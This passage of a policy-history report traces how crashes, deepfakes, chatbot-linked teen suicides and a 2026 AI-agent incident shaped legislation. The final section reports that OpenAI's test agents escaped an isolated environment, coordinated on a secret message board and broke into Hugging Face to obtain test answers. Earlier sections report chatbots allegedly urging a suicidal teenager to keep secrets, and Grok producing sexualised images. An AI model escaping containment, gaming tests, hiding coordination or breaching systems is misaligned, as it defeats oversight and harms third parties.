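Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to handle emergencies. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB called her distraction the probable cause, but it traced much of the problem to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The company's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager, had cut each car's crew from two operators to one, and rarely checked footage from the camera pointed at the operator. The board found that Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's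 decision to cross there while impaired by drugs also contributed.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*.

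### Two bills to speed up driverless cars

The House had passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote in September 2017. That November the Senate Commerce Committee sent a similar bill, the AV START Act, to the full Senate. No committee member had voted against either bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment*.

Federal safety standards assume that a car has a human driver, so they require equipment such as brake pedals. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) could exempt at most 2,500 of a manufacturer's vehicles a year from these standards. AV START would have raised the limit to 80,000. Both bills would also have preempted state rules on how companies design driverless cars. In return, companies would have had to tell NHTSA how they were dealing with safety, which federal guidance only encouraged them to do.

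About 40,000 people were dying on American roads each year, mostly in crashes involving human error. Automakers argued that the sooner driverless cars became common, the sooner that number would fall.

But AV START was in trouble before Herzberg died. Dianne Feinstein of California said in December 2017 that she strongly opposed it. On 14 March 2018 she and four other Democratic senators sent the sponsors a letter, published by the Office of Senator Tom Udall (2018), objecting that the bill would override state safety rules indefinitely even if NHTSA never wrote any to replace them. They wanted the preemption to expire after a set time, and asked for tighter limits on exemptions and safeguards on privacy and cybersecurity. The next day, three days before the crash, Insurance Journal's *Democratic Senators Call for Changes in Federal Autonomous Vehicle Bill* (2018) described the bill as "stalled".

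### What Herzberg's death changed

The bill's critics reacted at once. On 19 March a coalition of safety and consumer groups asked the committee to delay AV START until the NTSB had finished investigating, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Letter to Senate Commerce Committee regarding AV START Act* (2018). That delay would have prevented the bill from passing in that Congress, because the NTSB took 20 months to finish and all pending bills expired when the Congress ended in January 2019.

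John Thune of South Dakota, who chaired the committee and had written the bill with Gary Peters of Michigan, drew the opposite conclusion. He said Herzberg's death showed why Congress needed to update the rules and make manufacturers address safety. Both arguments were reasonable. Uber had been testing under voluntary federal guidance and very little state supervision, which was a reason to pass some federal law. The crash also suggested the technology was not ready for tens of thousands of exemptions.

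In July 2018, four months after the crash, Car and Driver's *Safety Advocates Sound Alarm on AV START Act* (2018) reported an estimate that 80 to 85 senators still supported the bill, far more than the 60 needed to end debate. The opponents relied on holds, which are warnings that a senator will refuse unanimous consent. Senate leaders could have forced a vote anyway, but that would have taken up scarce floor time. A handful of senators could therefore delay a popular bill, and Herzberg's death gave them a much better public reason to do so.

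Reason's *The Senate's Driverless Car Bill Is Broadly Deregulatory and Promisingly Bipartisan*, an article in a libertarian magazine that favoured the bill, blames the crash for making cautious senators warier and amplifying the critics. That is plausible, but the five senators it names as blocking the bill had all signed the letter four days before the crash, so the death seems to have strengthened their position more than it changed anybody's mind.

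Herzberg's death also changed the AV START bill. By December 2018 Republican staff were circulating a compromise that would have required driverless cars to "identify, detect and respond" to pedestrians and cyclists, as the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported. It would also have required manufacturers to report crashes of partially automated cars, which the original bill mostly did not cover. If AV START had passed that month, people might now remember Herzberg's death for strengthening a weak bill.

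### The dispute over arbitration

The bill didn't pass, partly because of a disagreement over arbitration clauses, which companies often put in their contracts to send any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Consumer groups had raised the issue with the committee on 2 March, 16 days before the crash. They feared that a passenger injured in a driverless taxi would have given up her right to sue by accepting an app's terms. The disagreement had little to do with pedestrians like Herzberg, who had agreed to no such terms with Uber.

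The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, wanted AV START to limit these clauses. Thune believed the association's support would win over most Democrats, so his staff spent months negotiating with it. In December the association said it could accept new language on arbitration and state lawsuits. Courtney recounts in *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support* that later the same week it read the rest of the draft and came out against the bill.

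Thune needed those Democrats because he hoped to attach AV START to a year-end spending bill, after an attempt to add it to a bill reauthorising the Federal Aviation Administration had failed. The Senate passed the spending bill without AV START, and on 19 December Thune told a reporter, "You can put a nail in that coffin." *Senate Bill to Regulate Self-Driving Cars Dead for Now* (Dodge, 2018) attributes the defeat to Democratic objections over privacy, safety and preemption. *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment* (Canis, 2021), a later report for Congress, emphasises preemption and the number of exemptions.

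Herzberg's death was therefore one cause among several, and the bill might have failed without it. All the other objections were on record before the crash. More than 80 senators favoured the bill, so its sponsors mainly needed a few opponents to give way. If the death made compromise look reckless, it would have made those opponents harder to win over.

An accident gives a pending bill's opponents the better argument when the bill would loosen the rules. Most of the accidents in earlier sections happened while Congress was considering tougher rules, and nobody could sensibly have cited the deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide as a reason to leave the 1906 drug law alone. Although AV START would have added some safety duties, its main purpose was to get more driverless cars on the road and limit states' power to regulate them.

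The defeat did not strengthen public protection, though. Companies could still run driverless cars that met the existing standards wherever a state allowed it, and the federal safety guidance remained voluntary. In November 2019 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a safety report from any company testing on public roads and check whether the company's safeguards were adequate. It also complained that Arizona still had no process for approving tests.

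### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi with nobody inside. The driver fled. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which the taxi was supposed to pull over, so it drove on for about 20 feet, dragging her at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

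The human driver was mostly at fault for the first impact, and Cruise's staff were anxious for the public to know it. But when they met officials the next day, none of them pointed out that Cruise's car had then dragged the woman. They tried to play a video of the whole incident, but lawyers Cruise later hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its early written reports to NHTSA.

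California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned about the dragging from another agency. On 24 October, 22 days after the collision, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change their software. Its chief executive resigned in November.

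The financial penalties came later and were small:

- **June 2024:** California's utilities regulator, which licenses taxi services, approved a penalty of $112,500 for withholding information.
- **September 2024:** Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports.
- **November 2024:** Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine to avoid prosecution.

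Those penalties total about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise when it stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Rising costs and competition also contributed to that decision, but losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did.

### Acting without a new law

NHTSA could punish Cruise for its reports because of an order it had issued in June 2021. Without waiting for Congress, the agency had used its existing powers to investigate defects and told manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. Companies had one day to report the more serious crashes, such as those that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or injured a pedestrian. After Herzberg's death, the NTSB had recommended requiring companies to show that a car was safe before testing it, but the order did not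 include this requirement.

NHTSA amended the order in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The last amendment, under the Trump administration, gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes and stopped requiring them to report some minor ones. Like the drilling rules after Deepwater Horizon, the change did not need a vote in Congress.

California enacted a law in September 2024, after the Cruise collision, but it mostly addressed other complaints. Driverless cars had been blocking fire engines in San Francisco for months, and police could not ticket a car with no driver. Starting in July 2026, the law lets police send a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule. It also requires companies to keep their cars out of an area when emergency officials tell them to. In April 2025 the DMV proposed broader rules that would require more detailed data and let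 the agency restrict part of a company's operations without suspending the whole permit.

Cruise's driverless cars were off the road before Congress could have held a hearing about the collision. Uber likewise halted its tests immediately after its 2018 crash, and Arizona's governor suspended them eight days later. It is much harder to argue that a new federal law is urgent when the dangerous cars are already out of use.

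This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Congress had failed to agree on a driverless-car bill for six years before the Cruise collision and might not have passed one even if California had not acted. The DMV was also able to act quickly because a 2012 California law, passed before anyone was selling rides in driverless cars, had put it in charge of permits. Arizona had no comparable permit system in 2018, so its governor had to step in personally. An agency's action can take the place of a new law after an accident only if an earlier law gave the agency the power to act.

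Quick action by a state can also make a federal bill harder to pass. After October 2023, Californians who opposed preemption could point to a time when the state's power to withdraw a permit had protected people.

### The bills of 2026

Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced versions of the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017 and 2021, and a new one in February 2026 after working on a draft with Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat. The new bill would require NHTSA to write safety standards for driverless cars by September 2027. It would also stop states from passing laws that "prohibit in whole or in part" the sale or introduction of automated driving systems, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026). Courts might have to decide whether a state could still suspend a company's permit, as California did to Cruise.

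The draft would have replaced NHTSA's crash-reporting order with a national database. In the version Latta introduced, manufacturers would have 30 days after a crash to report it, or 10 days after learning of it, compared with five days under the current order. States could not demand the same data from a company already sending it to the federal database.

A panel of the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. The full committee had been unanimous in 2017. By the time of the panel's vote, driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several cities, so members were considering rules for an existing business with a record of accidents.

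Legislation on driverless trucks got further. In May 2026 the House Transportation Committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion highway bill with a section on automated trucks. Manufacturers would have to present evidence that a truck was at least as safe as one with a human driver, under a standard the Transportation Department would write within two years. The bill would also put crash reporting into law, based on NHTSA's order. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* notes that the bill deliberately leaves existing liability rules alone, which avoids some of the argument that had lost AV START the trial lawyers' support.

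No truck accident prompted this proposal. Its sponsors put it in a must-pass bill, as Thune had hoped to do with AV START, but the House never voted on the highway bill. Around the start of December, Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) predicted that Congress would extend the existing law before it expired on 11 December and leave the long-term bill to the new Congress in January 2027. Rick Larsen, the Democrat who released the bill with the committee's Republican chair, will probably lead the committee then, so the section on trucks may well return.

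## Teenagers harmed by deepfakes and chatbots

In October 2023 teenagers at schools in Texas and New Jersey used AI to make fake nude pictures of girls they knew. Nineteen months later President Trump signed a federal law against publishing such pictures. Sewell Setzer, 14, died by suicide in 2024 and Adam Raine, 16, in 2025, both after long exchanges with AI chatbots. Their parents also campaigned for new laws, and several states passed them, but Congress had not passed any by December 2026. Both groups of families wanted tighter rules, so their accounts helped supporters of the pending bills, whereas Elaine Herzberg's death had helped opponents of the driverless-car bill.

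### From two schools to the Senate

On 2 October 2023, Elliston Berry, who was 14 and lived in Aledo, Texas, woke up to frantic texts from a friend. Someone had taken ordinary photos of Berry and two friends from social media and used AI to make the girls look naked. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that within a day, pupils were sharing fake pictures of nine girls. That month Francesca Mani, also 14, learned that boys at her high school in Westfield, New Jersey, had made similar pictures of her and other girls.

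Berry and her mother, Anna McAdams, spent months trying to get the pictures taken down. Snapchat did not answer McAdams's messages, according to FOX 13 News' *Pres. Trump signs 'Take It Down' Act bill*. She then contacted the office of Senator Ted Cruz, which drafted what became the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to TIME (2025). Berry and Mani testified at a hearing Cruz held in Texas. Mani said Cruz himself called a Snapchat executive to ask the company to remove the pictures of Berry.

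The bill became law in 11 months:

- **June 2024:** Cruz introduced it with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota.
- **December 2024:** The Senate passed it unanimously. Negotiators also put it in a year-end spending bill, but that version collapsed after Trump and Elon Musk attacked it.
- **January 2025:** Cruz became chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, which handled the bill.
- **13 February 2025:** The Senate passed it again, unanimously.
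- **3 March 2025:** Melania Trump, the first lady, held a White House event for the bill and brought Berry, as The 19th (2025) reported.
- **28 April 2025:** The House passed it by 409 votes to 2.
- **19 May 2025:** President Trump signed it.

At the signing, Cruz thanked Berry, Mani and two other campaigners, "whose relentless advocacy made this law possible", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*. The families mattered, since the bill began with McAdams's request. But unlike most victims' families, they also had the committee chair as their sponsor and the president's wife as an ally.

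The pictures also helped an older proposal. Since 2016 members of Congress had been trying to make it a federal crime to publish real intimate pictures without consent, but in 2022 Congress gave victims only a right to sue. Two school scandals about fake pictures then led Congress to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a crime to publish either real or fake ones without consent. This is some evidence that vivid cases can move a stalled proposal, although opponents had never fought this one as hard as the apple growers fought the food and drug bill.

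### A crime and a 48-hour deadline

The criminal part of the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) applies to anyone who knowingly publishes an intimate picture of an identifiable person online. A fake counts as a "digital forgery" if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must show that she did not consent to the fake's publication, that she had not exposed what it depicts in public, that it is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher meant to harm her or did harm her. If the victim is under 18, they must show that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade her, or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum sentence is two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when she is a minor.

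The law punishes people who publish the pictures or threaten to publish them. It does not prohibit making a fake and keeping it, and it puts no duty on companies that build AI image generators.

Its other main part addresses the problem McAdams had with Snapchat. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that mainly carry users' posts have had to give victims a way to request a picture's removal. After a valid request, the company has 48 hours to take the picture down and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty.

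Free-speech groups mostly objected to the removal duty. Companies risk a penalty if they leave up an unlawful picture, but they are protected from lawsuits if they remove a lawful one in good faith. The safest policy is therefore to remove almost anything someone complains about, and the Act does not require companies to let the poster appeal. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepted that the harm to victims was serious but called the law "a weapon of mass censorship". Trump gave the critics an example when he said he would use the law himself because, he claimed, nobody was treated worse online. The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, worried that platforms could be criminally liable for what their users posted.

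The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) likened the criminal part to state laws that the highest courts of six states had upheld. The removal duty had no such record. The drafting is also ambiguous. The criminal part distinguishes "intimate visual depictions" from "digital forgeries", but the removal duty mentions only the former, so a platform could argue that it need not remove fakes. The report also gave reasons for a court to reject that argument, and exempting fakes would be an odd result for a law prompted by fake pictures.

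### The Grok images

The next deepfake scandal was much larger. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X first limited the feature to paying users, then said in mid-January that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing.

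In June 2025 the British Parliament had made it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, but the government had not brought the offence into force when the scandal broke. It did so in February 2026. It also promised to ban "nudification" tools through a crime bill already before Parliament, a ban it had announced shortly before the scandal. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X under an existing law. The scandal sped up the government's response, but ministers had already chosen most of the measures.

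The European Commission opened its own investigation in January. The European Union was also negotiating a package to simplify and delay parts of its AI Act, and legislators added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The package became law in July 2026 and the ban took effect on 2 December, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original Act contained no such ban, so this is the clearest case of legislators adding to a law because of the Grok scandal.

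In the United States, the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January 2026, while the scandal was still in the news. The bill would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who made or shared them for at least $150,000. The Senate had also passed a version in July 2024, but the House did not act on it. In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bill that would require platforms to remove deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). By August the TAKE IT DOWN Act was still the only AI bill that this Congress had enacted, according to the law and lobbying firm Buchanan.

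The existing law probably made another one seem less urgent, as the Oil Pollution Act did after Deepwater Horizon. But it covered the Grok case poorly. Its removal duty would not take effect for another four months, and it applies to pictures showing nudity or sexual conduct, so many of the images of women in bikinis probably fell outside it. The families' campaign had been about classmates who made fakes and platforms that ignored complaints, whereas the business behind Grok both made the pictures and published them.

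### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer, who lived near Orlando, Florida, died in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google. Character.AI is an app on which people talk to invented characters. Garcia alleged that a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character drew her son into a sexual attachment and dismissed what he said about suicide, according to *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots*, a Western Journal column supporting new legislation.

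Adam Raine of California died in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT presented itself as the only one who understood him, displaced his family and friends, and urged him to hide his suicidal thoughts from them.

The companies dispute these accounts. Character.AI said it was heartbroken by Setzer's death and had added safety features. In court it argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots produce, but in May 2025 a federal judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground at that early stage. Google said it had not designed or managed the app. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so no jury ruled on her claims. OpenAI expressed sympathy for the Raines but denied that ChatGPT had caused their son's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that he had been suicidal long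 before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

People may turn to a chatbot because they are already suicidal, so a death after long conversations does not by itself show that the chatbot contributed. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million people a week sent ChatGPT messages with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among so many people, some would die even if the chatbot's answers were very good. The lawsuits' best evidence is therefore what the chatbots allegedly wrote, because encouraging a suicidal child to keep secrets is wrong whatever else is happening in the child's life.

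Both companies changed their products while legislators were still debating. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in November Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters.

### SB 243 and the other state laws

On 16 September 2025 Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. The FTC had just ordered seven companies to explain how they tested and monitored their chatbots for harm to children. But California acted before Congress. State Senator Steve Padilla had introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued. Garcia campaigned for the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October.

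SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It requires chatbot operators to tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a published procedure for responding to suicidal users. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. A person harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

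On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably cause harm, such as by encouraging self-harm. He said the bill might stop minors from using these tools altogether. The deaths helped get a law passed in California, but the governor chose the bill that was easier for the industry to accept.

New York went further with two laws. The first, in force since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second on 28 October 2026. It requires age checks and prohibits chatbots, when talking with minors, from claiming to be human, implying a personal relationship, flattering the user, or encouraging secrecy or isolation. The Indian Express'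 *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* reports that it takes effect in January 2027. The law covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as companion apps. The Straits Times' *New York passes law restricting children’s use of AI chatbots* reported that Tech:NYC, an industry group, criticised the law's "vague language".

The definition of a covered chatbot has become one of the main things companies lobby about. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) found companies trying to write state rules that exempted some of their key products. The article also profiles Cynthia Montoya of Thornton, Colorado, whose daughter Juliana started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. A legislature can therefore answer a family's campaign with a law that leaves out the most widely used chatbots. In October 2026, Florida's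 attorney general proposed combining limits on chatbots with age checks and parental consent for social media apps.

### The GUARD Act and the children's safety bills

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who had chaired the hearing with the parents, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The bill would ban AI companions for anyone under 18. On 30 April 2026, with parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watching, the Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0.

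The committee had weakened the bill to get it through, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The revised bill would require companies to verify ages only for companion chatbots, not for AI systems in general. The committee also softened a provision that would have made it a crime merely to offer a chatbot that posed a risk of sexual conversations with minors. Companies would still face fines of up to $250,000 for each offence. The Software and Information Industry Association opposed the bill because of its effects on privacy, free speech and innovation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought that even the revised definitions were unclear.

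Some senators who voted for GUARD had doubts about it. Alex Padilla of California wanted changes to age verification, and Cruz had introduced a competing bill based on parent-managed accounts that week. John Curtis of Utah and Adam Schiff of California proposed a third approach in June, and Andy Kim of New Jersey and Jon Husted of Ohio proposed a fourth in July.

GUARD then competed for attention with the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which covers social media and other platforms more broadly. KOSA is a much better example of a deadlock. Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee introduced it in 2022, and the Senate passed it in a package by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. Bereaved parents have campaigned for it throughout. In February 2026, campaigners in Los Angeles displayed pictures of 50 dead children on giant model smartphones, as shown in Roll Call's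 *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

The main dispute is over a "duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable care in designing their features to prevent harms such as suicidal behaviour and eating disorders. On 29 June 2026 the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 266 votes to 117. The bill replaced the duty of care with a requirement to have reasonable policies and procedures. Blumenthal had already called the House version "dead in the Senate". On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA with the duty intact, along with three other child-safety measures, some aimed at chatbots.

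On 30 September, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Paul argued that platforms would censor lawful speech to avoid liability, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*. On 3 November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress to pass the Senate version, which lets states keep stronger protections. Neither GUARD nor KOSA appears to have become law by 4 December, and both will expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

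### Why Congress acted on deepfakes

Harm from a deepfake has a clearer cause than harm from a chatbot, but that may not explain the difference, because legislators do not seem to have been waiting for proof. The deepfake is itself the injury, and the victim can show it to a platform or a senator. A suicide has many possible causes, and OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT was one of them. Yet *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, described children who died or harmed themselves "at the direction of AI chatbots", which no court had established, and nobody on the committee voted against the bill.

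Having an obvious remedy probably mattered more. Almost everyone agrees that someone should take down a fake picture posted online. But if a lonely boy spends his evenings talking to a chatbot, Congress could ban the product for children or require age checks, parental controls or a warning. By July 2026 senators had proposed at least four different chatbot bills, which gave each bill's sponsors a reason not to accept another. House and Senate sponsors had the same difficulty with the ROTOR and ALERT Acts, even though nobody disputed the harm in that case.

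The TAKE IT DOWN Act also cost companies less than GUARD would. Large platforms already had staff and software for removing pictures, and Snapchat and Meta supported the Act. It required nothing of AI developers, and few people wanted to defend a classmate who published fake nudes. GUARD would take away an entire group of customers and require checks on everybody else who wanted a companion chatbot. The committee vote was unanimous despite industry opposition, but that opposition gave senators more reasons to ask for changes before a floor vote.

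There was a constitutional difference, but it was smaller than it looks. Courts had years of experience with state laws against publishing intimate pictures, but little with bans on chatbots for minors. Age checks also burden adults, who have a right to read and speak anonymously. However, the removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act raised serious free-speech problems too, and Congress passed it anyway. The outcomes differed because no senator cared enough to object when Cruz's bill came up, while Paul did object to KOSA.

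A wide range of sponsors cannot explain the contrast. The U.S. Congress' official record of the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026) lists GUARD supporters from Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Mike Lee of Utah on the right to Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island and Chris Murphy of Connecticut on the left. That range is at least as broad as the partnership of Cruz and Klobuchar. Power over the agenda was more useful. Cruz wrote the deepfake bill and then took over the committee that handled it, and the White House lobbied for it. GUARD had no comparable help, and Cruz was promoting a rival chatbot bill.

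The comparison is also a little unfair because GUARD was only 13 months old in December 2026. The TAKE IT DOWN Act took 11 months and two Congresses to pass, and a new Congress could still pass a chatbot law in an ordinary amount of time. KOSA's latest failure to pass by unanimous consent came four years after the bill was introduced, which is stronger evidence that grieving parents and broad support may not be enough.

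### Whether child safety led to wider AI laws

Concern for children has helped protect other AI laws at least once. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Blackburn negotiated a compromise with Cruz, then abandoned it because she feared it would leave children exposed. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. That left states free to regulate every kind of AI, including frontier models, and that autumn Newsom signed California's law on frontier AI two weeks before he signed SB 243.

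But politicians can also separate child safety from other AI regulation. In December 2025 Trump ordered his advisers to propose a federal law that would override many state AI laws but leave state child-safety laws in place. If Congress passed such a law, the parents would lose their strongest reason to oppose preemption, and people worried about frontier AI would lose some of their most persuasive allies. The European Union made a similar trade in July 2026, when it banned deepfake tools and, in the same package, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later.

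On 29 July 2026 Cruz postponed a meeting on AI bills because senators could not agree on a package, and a week later the Senate Commerce Committee approved the child-safety bills. According to Buchanan, the AI package was delayed for lack of a bipartisan deal, so the child-safety bills did not replace a package that was ready to pass, although the timing resembles another substitution.

There is also little sign that work on chatbots turned senators into supporters of frontier regulation. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed federal testing of the most advanced models in September 2025, a month before they introduced GUARD. The child-safety bills would create little that a frontier law could use, because a company can verify every user's age without testing whether its model could help someone attack a power grid.

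## The Hugging Face attack and the frontier AI bills of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. An agent is an AI model that can act by itself, such as by running software or using the internet. The attack injured nobody, so there were no grieving parents to testify, as there had been for the chatbot bills. Members of Congress still introduced bills, opened investigations and called the attack a warning, but by 4 December they had not passed a law on frontier AI.

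### What OpenAI's agents did

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, so it had relaxed their usual refusals and put them in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to OpenAI (2026), which called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident", the models got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke in to get them.

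OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. Their 91-page analysis, published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report, focused on a secret message board the agents used to collaborate (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it did not say whose (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI's staff had noticed suspicious activity, but they learned that their own agents were the attackers only when they asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that it had already done so. OpenAI had also failed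 to act on several signs weeks earlier that its models were breaking out of their test environments (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

The known damage was small. The agents accessed a limited set of Hugging Face's internal data and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models it offers the public. OpenAI also found that the agents had accessed four accounts on other services.

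People could trace this harm to OpenAI more easily than Equifax's victims could trace an identity theft to Equifax. But the main victim, Hugging Face, was another technology company, and it wasn't asking anyone to punish OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in OpenAI's announcement that he was grateful for OpenAI's collaboration. By September, Nvidia was buying Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion.

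The attack fits most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, which includes events that only reveal possible future harm. It was sudden, and Congress and the public learned about OpenAI's role on the same day. Whether it was rare is less clear, because at the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations during tests, and Meta and Google made similar disclosures. Several incidents in one summer made the first harder to dismiss as a fluke, but they also risked making the next one seem routine.

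### The draft that came before the attack

Congress had a frontier AI proposal before the attack. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two days earlier President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models.

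The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. For three years, it would also have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

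Groups that wanted stricter AI rules criticized the draft because it would preempt state laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding the states a "generational mistake." His group had already started advertising against preemption in Trahan's state. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little protection to justify preemption. So the dispute that had stopped the privacy bills was already dividing supporters of AI regulation a month before the attack.

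The government also showed that it could sometimes act without a new law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its power over exports to issue a directive that took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline, because officials thought the models' safeguards against cyberattacks were too weak. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, argued that this proved the need for legislation. He wrote that Washington had improvised with a trade rule that left it no option between "do nothing" and a complete shutdown.

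### Two bills introduced on the same day

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, members of the House introduced two bipartisan bills on frontier AI. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act developed from their June draft (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

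The FRONTIER Act applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties grow with the size of the company. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels:

- **All frontier developers** would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
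- **Large developers** would also have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for an annual independent audit. These are companies with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion developing AI over the past three years.
- **Very large developers** would also have to hire a licensed organisation to judge continuously whether their precautions were good enough. These are companies with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period.

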